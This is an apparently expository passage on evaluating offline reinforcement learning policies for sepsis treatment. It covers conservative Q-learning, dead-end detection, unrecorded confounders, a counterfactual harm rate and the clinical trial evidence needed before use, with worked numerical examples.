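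Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, found that conservative Q-learning (CQL) can help. Their CQL policy gave high doses of vasopressor to the sickest patients, as doctors do, and resembled the doctors' choices more closely than ordinary Q-learning did. But their only evidence is this resemblance and plots of mortality against the gap between the policy's doses and the doctors', a kind of plot that Gottesman and colleagues had shown to be misleading. They did not estimate survival under the policy or count harmful doses, and they called for a quantitative evaluation before anyone uses it.

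More recent work also measures agreement with clinicians. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward when a recorded state and action are far from their nearest neighbours in the data. The method reached 86.4 percent "terminal agreement", against 75 percent without the penalty. Agreement is a weak measure of safety, because a policy that always agreed with the doctors would repeat all 21,489 hazardous decisions that Festor and colleagues counted. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) instead computes confidence bounds on the value of each treatment, which can show doctors when a recommendation has little support. These bounds apply to estimated outcomes and don't count hazardous doses.

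*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) combines pessimism with dead-end identification. Its networks estimate the distribution of each return and raise alarms based on CVaR. Training adds CQL's penalty, which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar treatments. In one of the two problems, death is the only event with a reward, so this pessimism about return means assuming a higher risk of death.

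They tested the method on 1,070 sepsis patients who survived and 167 who died. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Without CQL's penalty | With CQL's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the average return | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Estimates the distribution and uses CVaR | 0.774 | 0.791 |

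Either change alone gives most of the improvement. In theory, CVaR should add little here because, with only two possible returns, it just scales up the probability of death. Lowering α therefore has almost the same effect as lowering the risk threshold for an alarm. The gain must come mostly from better estimates by the network that learns the return distribution.

On average, the combined method raised its first alarm about 10 hours earlier than the original dead-end method. Killian and colleagues count correct and false alarms about patients rather than about harmful doses, and they do not claim that a treatment caused an outcome.

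### When the records omit the cause

They have good reason not to make that claim. A confounder is something that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and if it isn't in the records, a harmful dose can look safe. Suppose doctors can see that some patients are robust and others frail, but the records don't show it. A high dose of fluid raises mortality from 5 to 10 percent among robust patients and from 40 to 50 percent among frail ones. Doctors give it mostly to the robust:

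| Treatment | Robust patients | Frail patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 900 | 100 | 90 + 50 = 140 | 14 percent |
| Low dose | 100 | 900 | 5 + 360 = 365 | 36.5 percent |

The high dose harms both groups but looks much safer in the records. If a policy gave it to all 2,000 patients, 30 percent would die, compared with 22.5 percent if everyone received the low dose.

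Pessimism doesn't help in this example. Each dose has 1,000 records, so the standard errors are 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points, and subtracting a penalty of about that size can't offset a gap of 22.5 points. More data would make the learner more confident in the wrong dose. Importance weighting fails too. According to the records, every patient had an even chance of either dose, so every matching patient gets the same weight and the estimate for the high dose is again 14 percent. The effective sample size is 1,000, which makes the estimate look reliable.

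Confounding can also work in the other direction. Gottesman and colleagues note that sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so a helpful treatment can look harmful if the records don't show how sick each patient was. They stress that statistics alone can't prove the data contain every confounder, so clinicians have to judge whether something important is missing.

This problem also affects the dead-end results. Fatemi and colleagues found that patients who later died and those who survived had similar illness scores before the first flag, and take this as evidence that the two groups were not inherently different. But patients with the same score can still differ in ways the records don't show.

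### Harm to one patient and benefit to another

Even with every confounder recorded, a higher average survival rate doesn't show how many people a treatment harms. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm by comparing what happens to a patient with what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. The harm rate of treatment a relative to a reference treatment a′ is

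P( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

where Y(a) is the outcome under treatment a and x is the patient's recorded condition.

Suppose 90 percent of patients survive with a new treatment and 80 percent with the old one. The new treatment might save 10 percent of patients and harm nobody, or it might save 20 percent and kill 10 percent who would have survived with the old one. Even a perfect randomized trial couldn't show which is true, because no patient receives both treatments. Li, Wu and Shi therefore have to assume how strongly a patient's two possible outcomes are correlated, and recommend trying a range of correlations. They also assume that the records contain every confounder.

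Li, Wu and Shi's method subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from each outcome before training an ordinary learner. In the two-action problem with failure valued at 0, the risky action has a harm rate of 0.001 relative to the safe one. The agent avoids it only if β exceeds 199, the same threshold as for a direct penalty on failure. This method makes the comparison with current care explicit, but the designer must still decide how heavily to penalize a rare harm. A harm rate also counts a slightly worse outcome the same as a death, so they define a separate measure for the size of the loss.

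### From records to patients

In a 2025 JAMA paper, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues addressed a narrower question than the AI Clinician did. They learned a rule for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to the usual one, training it on 3,608 patients and testing it on records of 10,217 others. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, while doctors did so in 31 percent, so at least 56 percent never received a drug that the rule would have given them. When doctors' choices resembled the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower. One decision is easier to evaluate than the AI Clinician's choice among 25 possible doses every four hours, but the adjustment can cover only recorded differences between patients.

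Researchers have better evidence for systems that warn doctors but leave the choice of treatment to them. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) describes a prospective study of a sepsis alert called TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to an alert within three hours than when they didn't. The comparison wasn't randomized, so some of the difference may come from doctors responding faster to some kinds of patients than to others.

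*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) also used the AI Clinician's suggestions, in an experiment on how doctors prescribe in 24 patient scenarios. Such experiments can show whether doctors follow a bad suggestion, but they can't measure whether the system's good suggestions reduce deaths.

A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most evidence on using AI to tailor fluid treatment is still retrospective. It concludes that decision support is appropriate at this stage, but that unsupervised use will require stronger evidence.

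A randomized trial would balance unrecorded differences between patients on average. It would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20 to 18 percent. A trial of that size is feasible but would still miss rare harms. If the policy's doses killed one patient in a thousand, they would add about 6 deaths to the nearly 1,100 expected in its group, too few to detect from the death count alone.
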